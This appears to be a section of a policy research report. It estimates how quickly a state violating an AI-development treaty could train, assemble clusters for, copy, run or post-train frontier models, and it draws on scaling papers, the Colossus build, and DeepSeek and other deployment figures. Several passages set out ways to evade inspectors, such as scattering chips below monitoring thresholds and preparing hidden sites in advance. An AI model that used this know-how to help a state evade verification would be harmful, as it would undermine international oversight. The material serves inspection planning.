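Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain why a developer with few chips gains little by training for years. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, T. Starting early leaves more time to train, but starting late means better chips for the same money. If H(S) is the computing speed that the budget buys at the starting time S, the run yields

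total computation = H(S) × (T − S)

When H grows at a steady continuous rate g, this is greatest if T − S = 1 ÷ g. A developer who trains for longer than that would have got more done by starting later. Improvements in algorithms strengthen the case for waiting, because a developer usually has to choose a method at the start and keep it.

Epoch AI currently estimates that each year algorithms improve threefold and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. The combined growth rate is then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.4 a year, which makes the longest worthwhile run 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2). If run lengths keep growing as they have, they will reach this limit around May 2027 (confidence interval August 2025 to September 2029).

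A state that has hidden a fixed batch of chips can't easily buy better ones, so only better algorithms give it a reason to delay starting a run. If algorithms improve threefold a year (g = ln 3), the longest worthwhile run is about 11 months, so the four-year run in the table wouldn't make sense. But an agreement that slowed research on algorithms would make longer runs more attractive. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, a run of up to two and a half years could make sense.

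No corresponding economic argument sets a minimum length for a training run. Developers who buy chips want to keep them busy, and buying ten times as many to finish ten times sooner would be a poor use of money. Sevilla and colleagues point out that developers who rent chips do best to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many more of them. A state that takes over its own declared data centres for a secret run is in much the same position as a renter. It already has the chips, it has little reason to use only some of them, and every extra day adds to the risk of discovery. The minimum length of its run then depends on engineering.

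### Steps that have to follow one another

Training is a long series of steps. In each one, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the model's predictions (the gradient), and adjust the weights to improve them. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another. Extra chips can only help within a step, and the simplest way to use them is to make the batch larger, in the hope that the model will then need fewer steps.

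*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains why this works only up to a point. A batch is a sample of the data, so the gradient calculated from it contains random error. In a small batch this error dominates, so doubling the batch makes each step about twice as useful. In a very large batch the gradient is almost exact, so doubling the batch uses twice as much computation for nearly the same step.

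They relate the number of steps, S, to the amount of data processed, E, for a model that has to reach a given level of performance:

(S ÷ S_min − 1) × (E ÷ E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest possible number of steps, which takes enormous batches. E_min is the smallest possible amount of data, which takes tiny ones. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min ÷ S_min. For a batch of size B, it follows that

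S = S_min × (1 + B_crit ÷ B) and E = E_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit)

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. If the developer then uses ten times as many chips and makes the batch ten times as large, so that each step takes as long as before, the number of steps falls from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum, which shortens the run by 45%. The data processed, and with it the computation, rises from 2 to 11 times the minimum. Adding still more chips in this way can never make the run less than half as long as it was at the critical batch size.

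McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. The theory predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. They admit the derivation contains "many unfounded assumptions", so the curve shows roughly what shape the trade-off takes but not where the limit lies for a particular model.

For language models, the limit seems to depend mostly on the amount of training data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with between 85 million and 1.2 billion weights. They defined the critical batch size as the size at which a run needs 20% more steps than it would under perfect scaling. According to their fits, a model with ten times as many weights, trained on the same data, has a critical batch size only about 22% larger. If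 the data also grow tenfold, it is about three times as large. This favours a violator, because bigger runs use more data and can therefore make use of more chips at once.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a paper of 2025 on choosing training data, restates their result as a formula for D training tokens:

critical batch in tokens = 22.91 × D^0.47

For 10 trillion tokens, the 2025 formula gives a batch of about 30 million tokens and a run of about 340,000 steps. To finish within a day, the chips would have to complete about four steps a second. These estimates extrapolate a long way from small models and could be much too high or too low.

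Developers can also partly overcome this limit. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that, in experiments on models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them during training gave the smaller model a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps. Better methods of adjusting the weights also help. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that one such method, Muon, reaches a better result than the usual method, AdamW, in the same number of steps.

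Shortening a training run is harder for a state that is short of data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) examines models trained many times over on a limited pool of text. One recipe, extrapolated from the experiments, would need only 6,144 H100s but take 22.6 years. Extra chips could shorten the run, but using them to process larger batches can make the model worse, and using them to split up each step adds overhead.

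### Delays between chips

Chips that share a training step have to exchange results, and beyond some number of chips, they spend a growing share of their time waiting for each other. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate where this begins. They consider splitting a run among chips by batch, within individual layers, across the sequence of layers, or by the specialised sub-networks that some models contain, and then search for the fastest combination.

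For a three-month run on H100s, they find that utilisation starts to drop at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Above roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP, no number of chips can finish the run in that time. Both figures are far beyond anything in Epoch AI's list. But in their formulas, both limits shrink with the square of the time available, so a developer who wants to finish in nine days instead of 90 reaches each limit at a hundredth of the size.

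The outer limit comes from delays that no amount of hardware removes. Data have to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and each operation takes a minimum time:

shortest duration = 4 × L × t × (D ÷ B)

L is the number of blocks of layers, t the delay for each operation, D the number of training tokens and B the batch size in tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use 100 blocks, 9 microseconds and 4 million tokens, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. With their rule of 20 training tokens per weight, their formulas give these limits for runs of the sizes considered here:

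| Total FLOP | H100s beyond which utilisation starts to fall | Shortest duration with any number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 18,000 | 27 minutes |
| 2 × 10^25 | 82,000 | 2 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 | 410,000 | 10 hours |

Nobody could reach the durations in the last column, because a state would need an absurd number of chips and they would stand idle most of the time. The middle column is more useful. A state with 100,000 H100s could use them all on a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with little loss of efficiency. For a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have slightly more chips than it could use efficiently, and for 10^24 FLOP, over five times as many. The extra chips would still shorten the run, since utilisation falls only with about the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Allowing for that fall, the 10^24 FLOP run would take 11 or 12 hours instead of the seven in the first table.

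Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that their estimates of run size could be off by one or two orders of magnitude, which means a factor of three to ten in the number of chips. The largest unknown is how fast the critical batch grows with training computation. They cautiously assume that it grows with the sixth root. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has reported growth with about the cube root, which would raise the limit on an efficient three-month run from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that figure rather optimistic.

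All of this assumes the fast connections of a purpose-built data centre. The draft treaty takes advantage of this dependence by proposing to slow the cables in declared facilities. A state that spread a run across several sites would also face slower links.

### Failures

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave broken hardware out of their model. They expect failures in clusters of a million chips to be a serious nuisance but "likely manageable".

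Hardware failures matter even in short runs. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook Meta's engineers kept while training OPT, a language model released in 2022. The engineers couldn't train on their cluster of 128 servers for more than one or two days at a stretch, because parts kept failing and staff had to find and fix the faults by hand. If each server held eight chips, the cluster had a failure about every 1,000 to 2,000 chip-days.

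A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 580,000 chip-days, whether the state uses 10,000 chips for 58 days or 100,000 for 5.8. Even at the lower of OPT's failure rates, either run would have about 290 failures. But each failure can stop the whole cluster until the engineers restart from the last saved copy of the weights. If each restart took ten minutes, the failures would take up two days in total, which is 3% of the 58-day run and about a third of the 5.8-day run.

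The OPT evidence is old and comes from a small cluster, and the ten minutes are an assumption. Developers have since kept far larger clusters running for three months, so failures don't prevent large runs. A state that had prepared carefully would automate its restarts and keep spare chips running. Still, failures will probably make a fast run take somewhat longer than the formula gives, and the first attempt may go badly.

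### Training a large model in two minutes

The shortest published training times come from MLPerf, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, in which companies compete to train a given model to a set quality. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave reports times for DeepSeek-V3 of 5.54 minutes with 2,048 Nvidia GB300 chips, 3.09 minutes with 4,096 and 2.02 minutes with 8,192.

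These times measure how long it takes to reach a quality target, which requires only a tiny part of a full training run, not how long it takes to train a model from scratch. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that Microsoft reached the target for Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes with 8,192 GB200 chips. Completing the original run's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time would have required each chip to run at about 11,000 times the peak speed of an H100.

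The benchmark does test how well thousands of chips work together. In CoreWeave's results, four times as many chips were only 2.7 times as fast, so the largest cluster used 46% more chip time than the smallest to reach the same quality. CoreWeave describes this scaling as "near-linear", which overstates it. A loss of that size would cut utilisation from 40% to 27%. The benchmark can't show how a cluster of 100,000 chips would perform, or whether it would maintain its speed for a week. The companies also tune their systems for the test, so a state improvising with diverted chips would probably do worse.

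### Experiments before the final run

The durations so far cover only the run that produces the finished model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) draw on evidence that emerged after the stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They find that most of the computing power companies use for research and development goes to experiments at various scales, producing artificial training data, and models that are never released.

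If the final run uses less than half of the total computation, a state that had to repeat all the work would need more than twice the computation of that run. The 58-day run would become a programme of at least four months on the same chips. It would probably take longer, because researchers have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

A violating state that already has a developer's complete recipe (the code, the settings and the prepared data) could skip most of this work. Much of the spending goes on finding out which ideas work, which the state would already know, and some goes on other products. Companies in the United States and China have trained large models before, and either government could use their files and their staff, who would still know how to do it after an agreement took effect.

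Even with the recipe, the state might have to adapt the software to different chips or a different network, and some faults appear only when many thousands of chips run together. Small practice runs, which the draft treaty permits below 10^22 FLOP, wouldn't reveal those faults. Sevilla and colleagues mention that errors sometimes force developers to discard a half-finished run. One such restart would make training take 50% longer.

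An inspectorate that followed the IAEA would assume that the state had already tested its processes, and would count only the final training run. That seems the right standard for a country that is home to an experienced developer. It is very cautious for a state training its first large model, which would likely need several times as long.

### How long a new model would take

The table gives a range of durations for the final run alone, assuming a working data centre and a known recipe. The short end assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues do. The long end assumes 16-bit arithmetic at a quarter of peak speed, which leaves room for failures and for losses like those in the MLPerf results. The entry for 10^24 FLOP on 100,000 chips also includes the communication delays implied by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model.

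| Total FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1–5 days | 4–20 hours |
| 2 × 10^25 | 3–13 weeks | 2–9 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.6–6 years | 2–8 months |

Real training runs support two of these entries well. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at about the speed of 12,400 H100s, which implies that 10,000 chips would take around two months to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP. xAI trained Grok 3 at about the speed of 113,000 H100s, and at that speed 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take a little over four months. The entry of 1.6 to 6 years is calculated correctly, but a state facing a run that long would wait for better algorithms or find more chips.

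The entries in hours and days are less certain. No run above 10^24 FLOP in Epoch AI's list took less than 14 days. But commercial developers have had little reason to go faster, and the known limits on batch size and communication don't rule out shorter runs, so an inspectorate would be unwise to rely on the lack of precedent. Still, nobody has publicly trained a model of GPT-4's size in a week, and a state that tried would have to do it in secret, without being able to rehearse at full scale.

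## How quickly diverted chips can become a working cluster

These training times assume that the chips are installed, connected and powered. A state that takes chips out of a declared data centre must first move them to a building with enough electricity and cooling, install the servers in racks, connect them with a fast network, and test the system until it can sustain a training run. If that takes four months, inspectors who notice the empty racks in the second month still have time to raise the alarm, even if training would take only a week.

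The best evidence on how long these steps take comes from companies that build openly and as fast as they can. They have new chips delivered, so their records don't cover removing racks from one building and driving them to another. Within one country, that move probably takes days, and the other steps take longer. In any case, the IAEA doesn't count transport as part of conversion time.

### The fastest build so far

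In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee. Nvidia, which supplied the chips and the network, reported that the two companies built the facility and the computer in 122 days (NVIDIA, 2024). Training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* also gives 122 days and says others had told the company to expect 24 months. It says doubling the cluster to 200,000 chips took another 92 days. It also gives 276 days from groundbreaking to the doubled cluster, 62 more than the sum of those two figures, so the second phase probably didn't start as soon as the first ended.

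Both companies benefit from a reputation for speed, but Epoch AI, which dates construction from satellite images and company statements, gives nearly the same total. The table combines its dates with the others. The date of the first rack is calculated by assuming that NVIDIA's 19 days ended when Musk announced that the system had gone live.

| Date | Days since work began | Stage |
|---|---|---|
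| 24 April 2024 | 0 | Construction starts |
| About 3 July | 70 | First rack arrives |
| 22 July | 89 | Training begins |
| 11 August | 109 | 25,000 H100-equivalents running |
| 2 September | 131 | 100,000 H100-equivalents running |
| 17 February 2025 | 299 | 200,000 chips running |

xAI converted a building that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux, so the 122 days did not include constructing one. When training began at the end of the 19 days, xAI had around 32,000 chips in place, according to an estimate reported by Data Center Dynamics. That is more than Epoch AI counts three weeks later, possibly because some of the chips had no power yet. Getting from the first rack to the full 100,000 chips took about two months.

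Most builders are slower. For American data centres in general, Epoch AI assumes it takes 150 days from finishing the roof to starting operation, which covers fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't there by then, Epoch AI assumes a later start.

### Electricity, cables and faults

Electricity was the slowest part of the Memphis project. The H100s in a cluster of 100,000 draw about 70 megawatts (MW) by themselves, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*. The rest of the servers and the network bring that to about 150 MW. Epoch AI's record for Colossus has a slightly lower figure, 139 MW, for the same number of chips. Cooling comes on top. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the relation it uses:

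computing power draw = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

site power = computing power draw × 1.2 to 1.4

The factor of 1.14 covers networking and other equipment outside the AI servers. The servers draw about 122 MW of the 139 MW, and the whole site needs 167–195 MW. A planner who allowed 130 MW for 100,000 H100s would cover the servers but only part of the network and none of the cooling.

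In July 2024 xAI could draw only 8 MW from the grid, enough for fewer than 6,000 H100s with their servers, so it brought in mobile generators, Tom's Hardware reported at the time. The site's substation didn't connect to the main grid until 2025, when it supplied 150 MW, according to Tom's Hardware. If xAI had waited for the substation, the build would have taken much longer. Its next site, Colossus 2, also got its first power from gas turbines.

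Newer chips ease this constraint because they need less electricity for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026, estimates that the site has the computing power of 1.11 million H100s and that its equipment draws 946 MW. That is 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.39 at the first Colossus. At that rate, a state that diverted newer chips could run the equivalent of 100,000 H100s on about 85 MW, plus cooling, so it might be able to use a site that couldn't power that many actual H100s.

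The network takes time to build because it has so many parts. Teague and colleagues cite a reference design for 8,192 chips that uses 292 switches, each with its own carefully planned cabling. A state that takes only the servers needs to have switches ready. The type of network also affects speed. NVIDIA says its own version of Ethernet, a common networking standard, kept data moving through Colossus at 95% of capacity, where the ordinary version would have managed 60%. NVIDIA sells the product, but its figures suggest that an improvised network could be considerably slower.

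NVIDIA's 19 days end when training begins, so they leave out whatever time xAI then needed to make the run stable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B training run, on 16,384 H100s, was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. That is about one interruption per 2,100 chip-days, close to the lower of the two failure rates for OPT. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Technicians would need access to the hardware throughout the run, because some faults need a person to unplug a connector or clean a cable.

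### Four months and twelve months

Finke's notice period is based on build times from Epoch AI of four months for the fastest completed site and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt (1,000 MW) site. The four-month figure matches Colossus, though Colossus was set up in an existing building.

The second was xAI's own projection that Colossus 2 would take one year to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of site power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives this as the short end of a range across sites, with 3.6 years as the long end. The range relied on forecasts, since Epoch AI expected the first of these sites to reach a gigawatt in 2026.

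Colossus 2 was due to reach a gigawatt in February 2026. By 15 June, Epoch AI estimated that it had at least 830 MW for its AI servers alone, or at least a gigawatt with cooling and other equipment. So xAI needed between 12 and 16 months. Other projects have slipped too. Epoch AI had expected OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to pass a gigawatt in July 2026, but its April *Changelog* entry moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November.

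Build times also vary a lot at smaller sites. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, Colossus 2 took six months to reach 200 MW, while comparable clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months. For diverted chips, 200 MW, enough for 100,000 H100s, is a more useful comparison than a gigawatt. A gigawatt site would hold more than half a million H100s, and losing track of that many would be a more serious failure for an inspectorate than visiting too rarely.

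These build times are a poor guide to a secret project, which could be faster or slower. It could be faster because a state planning a diversion can do the slowest work before it diverts any chips. If the building, power supply and cooling are ready, the state skips the work that took the first 70 days in Memphis, as well as the wait for the grid. It then only has to install and test the chips, which took xAI 19 days to the first training and about two months to the full cluster.

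But xAI had advantages that a violator would lack. Nvidia helped build the cluster, suppliers could deliver directly to the site, and xAI did not have to hide its generators. A state that has to keep its staff small and its deliveries inconspicuous will probably install chips more slowly. The size of the delay is not publicly known, because nobody has published the schedule of a secret AI data centre.

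### What concealment can cost

Underwater data centres are an extreme case. Companies have put servers in sealed capsules on the seabed because seawater cools them cheaply, and some people have suggested that a state could hide chips there. Teague and colleagues examine whether such a site could support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They find that power and cooling are manageable and that the main obstacle is maintenance, because nobody can open a capsule on the seabed to replace a failed part.

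Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed underwater capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but the failed servers stayed off until the company raised the capsule. Ordinary computing can tolerate this because other servers take over the work, but a large training run depends on all its chips and connections working together. Sealing the capsule also does not prevent faults in the optical links. A state would have to install many spare chips and connections or find a way to make repairs under water.

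Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state could do it, at great expense and after a long delay, neither of which they estimate. Existing projects also suggest the delay would be long. The Chinese company Highlander began tests off Hainan in 2021, opened its first commercial module in 2023 and added a second in 2025. Its target is 100. The pace may partly reflect commercial demand, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, and no independently verified capsule has been that powerful.

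They consider hidden sites on land, whether underground or in ordinary industrial buildings, much easier to build and maintain than underwater ones, so a sensible violator would choose a site on land. An inspectorate therefore shouldn't count on the delays of an underwater project for extra time.

### Whether the state needs a single cluster

A state could spread the chips over many small sites and train a single model across them instead of building one large site. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would need about 7 MW apiece for their computing equipment, and builders could work on all of them at once. The state would then not have to wait for a 200 MW site to be built.

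Large companies already train AI models across more than one site. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, calls Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training". But Google's data centres are large and purpose-built, and Google can connect them however it likes. Training across sites gets harder as the sites get smaller and the links between them get slower.

Training over slow links between sites is practical only if the sites exchange far less data than the full gradient after every step, and that can make the model worse or the run less efficient. A rough calculation shows why, using the illustrative model from the first section, with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data. Its gradient has one number per weight, or 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, which takes 64 seconds to send over a link of 25 gigabits per second. Sending the full gradient after each of about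 340,000 steps would take more than eight months, while 10,000 H100s in one building could finish the whole run in 17 days.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relied on this obstacle. It counted chips in different places together towards its cluster limit if the links between them carried more than 25 gigabits per second in total, which is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. It also covered chips on slower links if they worked on the same task, but inspectors who found one small group of chips would struggle to prove it was part of a larger network.

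In April 2026 a researcher at the same institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed closing this gap. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* adds a second limit to the definition, so that a group of chips also counts as a cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters, and that the violator would need five times as many clusters.

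MIRI doesn't estimate how this would affect assembly time, but the effect could be large. Technicians would have to visit each of the network's tens of thousands of small installations to set it up and maintain it. At 100 a day, setting up 20,000 installations would take 200 days, while a fifth as many would take 40. The tighter definition might therefore add months to this path, besides giving more people a chance to report it.

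The estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates results from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. At frontier scale, distributed training may work worse than estimated, or better methods may remove much of the loss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on chips rather than data centres partly because it expects such progress. A planner setting the inspection interval therefore can't assume that a violator has to wait for a large building, even if satellites would spot one.

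### When assembly adds to the interval

Assembly takes no time if the chips stay in the declared data centre, as when a state expels the inspectors or disguises a forbidden run as permitted work.

It is also close to zero if the state diverts chips gradually, because it can install each batch as it arrives. By the time the missing chips add up to a dangerous quantity, only the last batch still needs connecting. The same is true if the state adds chips to a secret cluster that existed before the agreement. Very small diversions also need hardly any assembly. A technician could have two servers, which hold 16 H100s, running within a day.

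The remaining case is the abrupt removal of thousands of chips to another site. Construction time counts here only if the planner has good reason to think that the state has no suitable site, which the strict IAEA assumption about facilities would rule out. The planner can still include installation time while assuming that the state has prepared everything else, because nobody can install chips before having them.

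How much it adds depends on the size of the run. The table is for a state with 100,000 H100s and a known recipe. The middle column repeats the training times from the previous section. The last column assumes a prepared site and installation at the pace of Colossus. For the two smaller runs, it also assumes that the state starts training on day 19 with 32,000 chips, because waiting for the rest would make the run finish later.

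| Total FLOP | Chips stay where they are | Chips move to a prepared site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 4–20 hours | about 3 weeks |
| 2 × 10^25 | 2–9 days | 4–7 weeks |
| 5 × 10^26 | 2–8 months | 4–10 months |

For a run at the draft treaty's limit, assembly takes up nearly all of the interval in the last column. Monthly visits at random times would have a good chance of finding the empty racks before the run ended, but almost no chance of catching the same run if it took place in a declared data centre.

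Assembly could take less than three weeks, though. That figure comes from a single project, in which xAI was filling a far larger cluster than a run of 10^24 FLOP requires. With 5,000 chips, that run takes between two and ten days, and a practised crew might install that many in less than a week. For a cautious estimate, an inspectorate would have to allow only days for assembling removed chips and no assembly time for chips that stay in place.

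## What existing model weights make possible at once

A state that already has suitable weights can skip training, usually the longest step for a large model. It only has to load the weights onto chips and give the model tasks. If the chips stay in their declared data centre, loading is the only delay. The danger depends on how many copies the chips can run, whether the model needs further training first, and whose weights the state has.

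### Copying and loading

Loading time is a simple division:

loading time = file size in bits ÷ bandwidth

File sizes vary widely among three Chinese models with published weights. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, has about 660 billion weights, according to the developer's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), or 660 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Its successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights. Spheron, which rents out AI chips, says one server with eight H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) holds V4 Pro with about 250 gigabytes to spare, which implies a file of roughly 880 gigabytes. Kimi K3, by Moonshot AI, has just under 3 trillion weights, or about 3,000 gigabytes at one byte each.

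The slowest link in the table is a good office internet connection. The middle one is the draft treaty's limit on links between clusters. The fastest is the combined network capacity of a server with eight H100s, as given in t6page's *大规模 EP 部署实测*, Chinese notes on large deployments.

| Model | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 25 gigabits per second | At 3,200 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
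| DeepSeek-R1 | 660 GB | 1.5 hours | 3.5 minutes | 1.7 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 880 GB | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Kimi K3 | 3,000 GB | 7 hours | 16 minutes | 8 seconds |

The times in seconds are unrealistic because storage rarely delivers data that fast and the software also needs time to start. But even at a hundredth of the full speed, DeepSeek-R1 would reach a server in under three minutes. Each server that has the file can copy it to another, so the number of servers with a copy doubles every round. Reaching the 1,250 servers that hold 10,000 chips takes eleven rounds, or about half an hour at the reduced speed. Loading therefore adds very little to the days or weeks needed to install diverted chips.

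Separate copies of a model also don't need to exchange data, so a state can put its chips in many small rooms with ordinary internet connections. DeepSeek-R1 fits on two servers with eight H100s each, and 16 H100s is the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. A state with 10,000 diverted H100s could set up 625 such pairs of servers in different buildings, and each pair would be far too small for satellites to notice.

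### How many copies the chips can run

"Copy" can mean two things. One is a set of weights in memory, of which 10,000 H100s could hold 625 for DeepSeek-R1. But each set can work on many tasks at the same time, because the chips process one token for each task in turn. The more useful count is the number of these parallel tasks, or streams, since each stream can be an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself). It follows from two speeds:

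streams per chip = output tokens per second per chip ÷ output tokens per second per stream

DeepSeek's service produced 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours, at 20–22 tokens per second for each stream, according to company figures reported in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). The service used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s, according to the blog yfgit2012 (2025). The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. Each chip therefore produced about 1,070 tokens per second, enough for about 51 streams. At that rate, 1,000 chips would run about 51,000 streams, and 10,000 would run about half a million.

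Independent benchmarks give much lower numbers. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 116 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 30 tokens per second, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens and outputs of about 1,000. The figure appears to include input tokens. If so, only a ninth of the tokens are output, and one chip supports less than half a stream. For V4 Pro on H200s, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T* reports 344 tokens per second per chip at 19 per user, which is two streams per chip if the mix of input and output is the same. The H800 and H200 have about the same peak computing power as the H100, so each counts as one H100-equivalent here.

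| Measurement | Streams per chip | Streams on 1,000 chips | Streams on 10,000 chips | Chips for 100,000 streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | 51 | 51,000 | 510,000 | 2,000 |
| V4 Pro benchmark | 2 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 benchmark | 0.4 | 430 | 4,300 | 230,000 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than 100, probably in part because 56% of the input to DeepSeek's service was text the system had already processed and stored, while the benchmark has long inputs and asks for faster answers. DeepSeek also spreads each model over many servers, which lets it handle far more streams at once. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from LMSYS, a group that develops open software for running models, reports that each of nine connected servers produced 5.2 times as many output tokens as a server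 working in a separate pair. A state that scattered its chips to hide them would therefore lose perhaps four-fifths of its streams.

Any estimate of copies per chip may also be out of date within months. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that software improvements raised the output of the same newer Nvidia chips fivefold between April and June 2026. A state that uses published software gets such gains without doing any research.

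Counting in H100-equivalents adds another error, because running a model depends more on memory than on peak speed. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, has only 15% of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Yet LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that a server with eight H20s produced 5,700 output tokens per second in a test. That is about a third of what LMSYS measured on eight H100s, under partly simulated conditions, with inputs of similar length. A stock of H20s that counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents could therefore run about twice as many copies as 1,000 real H100s. Inspectors concerned about copies would have to count memory as well, which MIRI's proposal to redefine clusters does for a different reason.

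Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts tokens into workers by comparing the tokens an AI system processes in a day with the amount a person reads, thinks and writes. The result applies only to tasks that current AI can do. A stream at 21 tokens per second produces about 1.8 million tokens a day, far more than anyone writes, but more copies of a model may not help with work the model can't do. Half a million streams are therefore not equivalent to half a million researchers.

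### What further training costs

If the model falls short of what the state wants, post-training may close the gap. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented large example. DeepSeek built it from an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. R1 rivalled o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model.

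According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, then R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to about 147,000 chip-hours, with under 12 days of training. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported that the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2025 put the cost at $294,000. That works out to $2 per chip-hour.

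The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that this figure excludes the much larger cost of V3, the base model for R1. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1?* puts V3's pre-training at 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about $5.3 million. A state that downloaded V3 could therefore have skipped about 95% of the computation needed to produce R1.

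The draft treaty bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, but even that limit might not cover a project of this size. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses only 5–20% of the chips' peak computing capacity, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers. At that rate, R1's 147,000 chip-hours correspond to between 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

Papers on 2026 models report less post-training, but these models are regional or specialised. The largest amount is in *Thomson* (2026), which adapts existing models for national use. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) covers Indian languages, *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a European model, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) covers Cantonese. The cheapest is *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains an agent to research questions and write reports. Where a paper gives no price, the cost in the table assumes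 $2.49 per chip-hour, the H100 rental price on 28 April 2026 in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026). Newer chips such as the B200 probably cost more to rent.

| Source | Chips | Chip-hours | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 512 H800s | 147,000 | 12 days | $294,000 |
| *Thomson*, larger model | B200s | 88,000 | no figure | $219,000 |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | H200s | 18,000 | no figure | $45,000 |
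| *EngGPT2* | A100s | 4,000 | no figure | €8,000 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, main reinforcement run | 16 | 1,223 | 76 hours | $3,000 |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | 8 A100s | 753 | 4 days | $1,700 |

These figures mostly cover successful runs. Failed attempts added 775 chip-hours to the 1,697 that *CantoneseLLM v2* reports for this type of training, and the paper on the Indian model leaves out discarded runs and experiments. DeepSeek also tried its method on a smaller model first. As with pre-training, a state without the recipe would need more compute than the table shows.

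Extra chips shorten this kind of training less than one might expect, because the tokens of a single answer have to be generated one after another. In the main Cantonese run, answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the maximum of 16,384, and the other chips sat idle until those finished. Generating answers took 770 of the 889 seconds in a typical step. Generating each answer faster would reduce that time, but generating more answers in parallel wouldn't. With the longest answers generated at 100 tokens per second, a 300-step run would still take about 14 hours.

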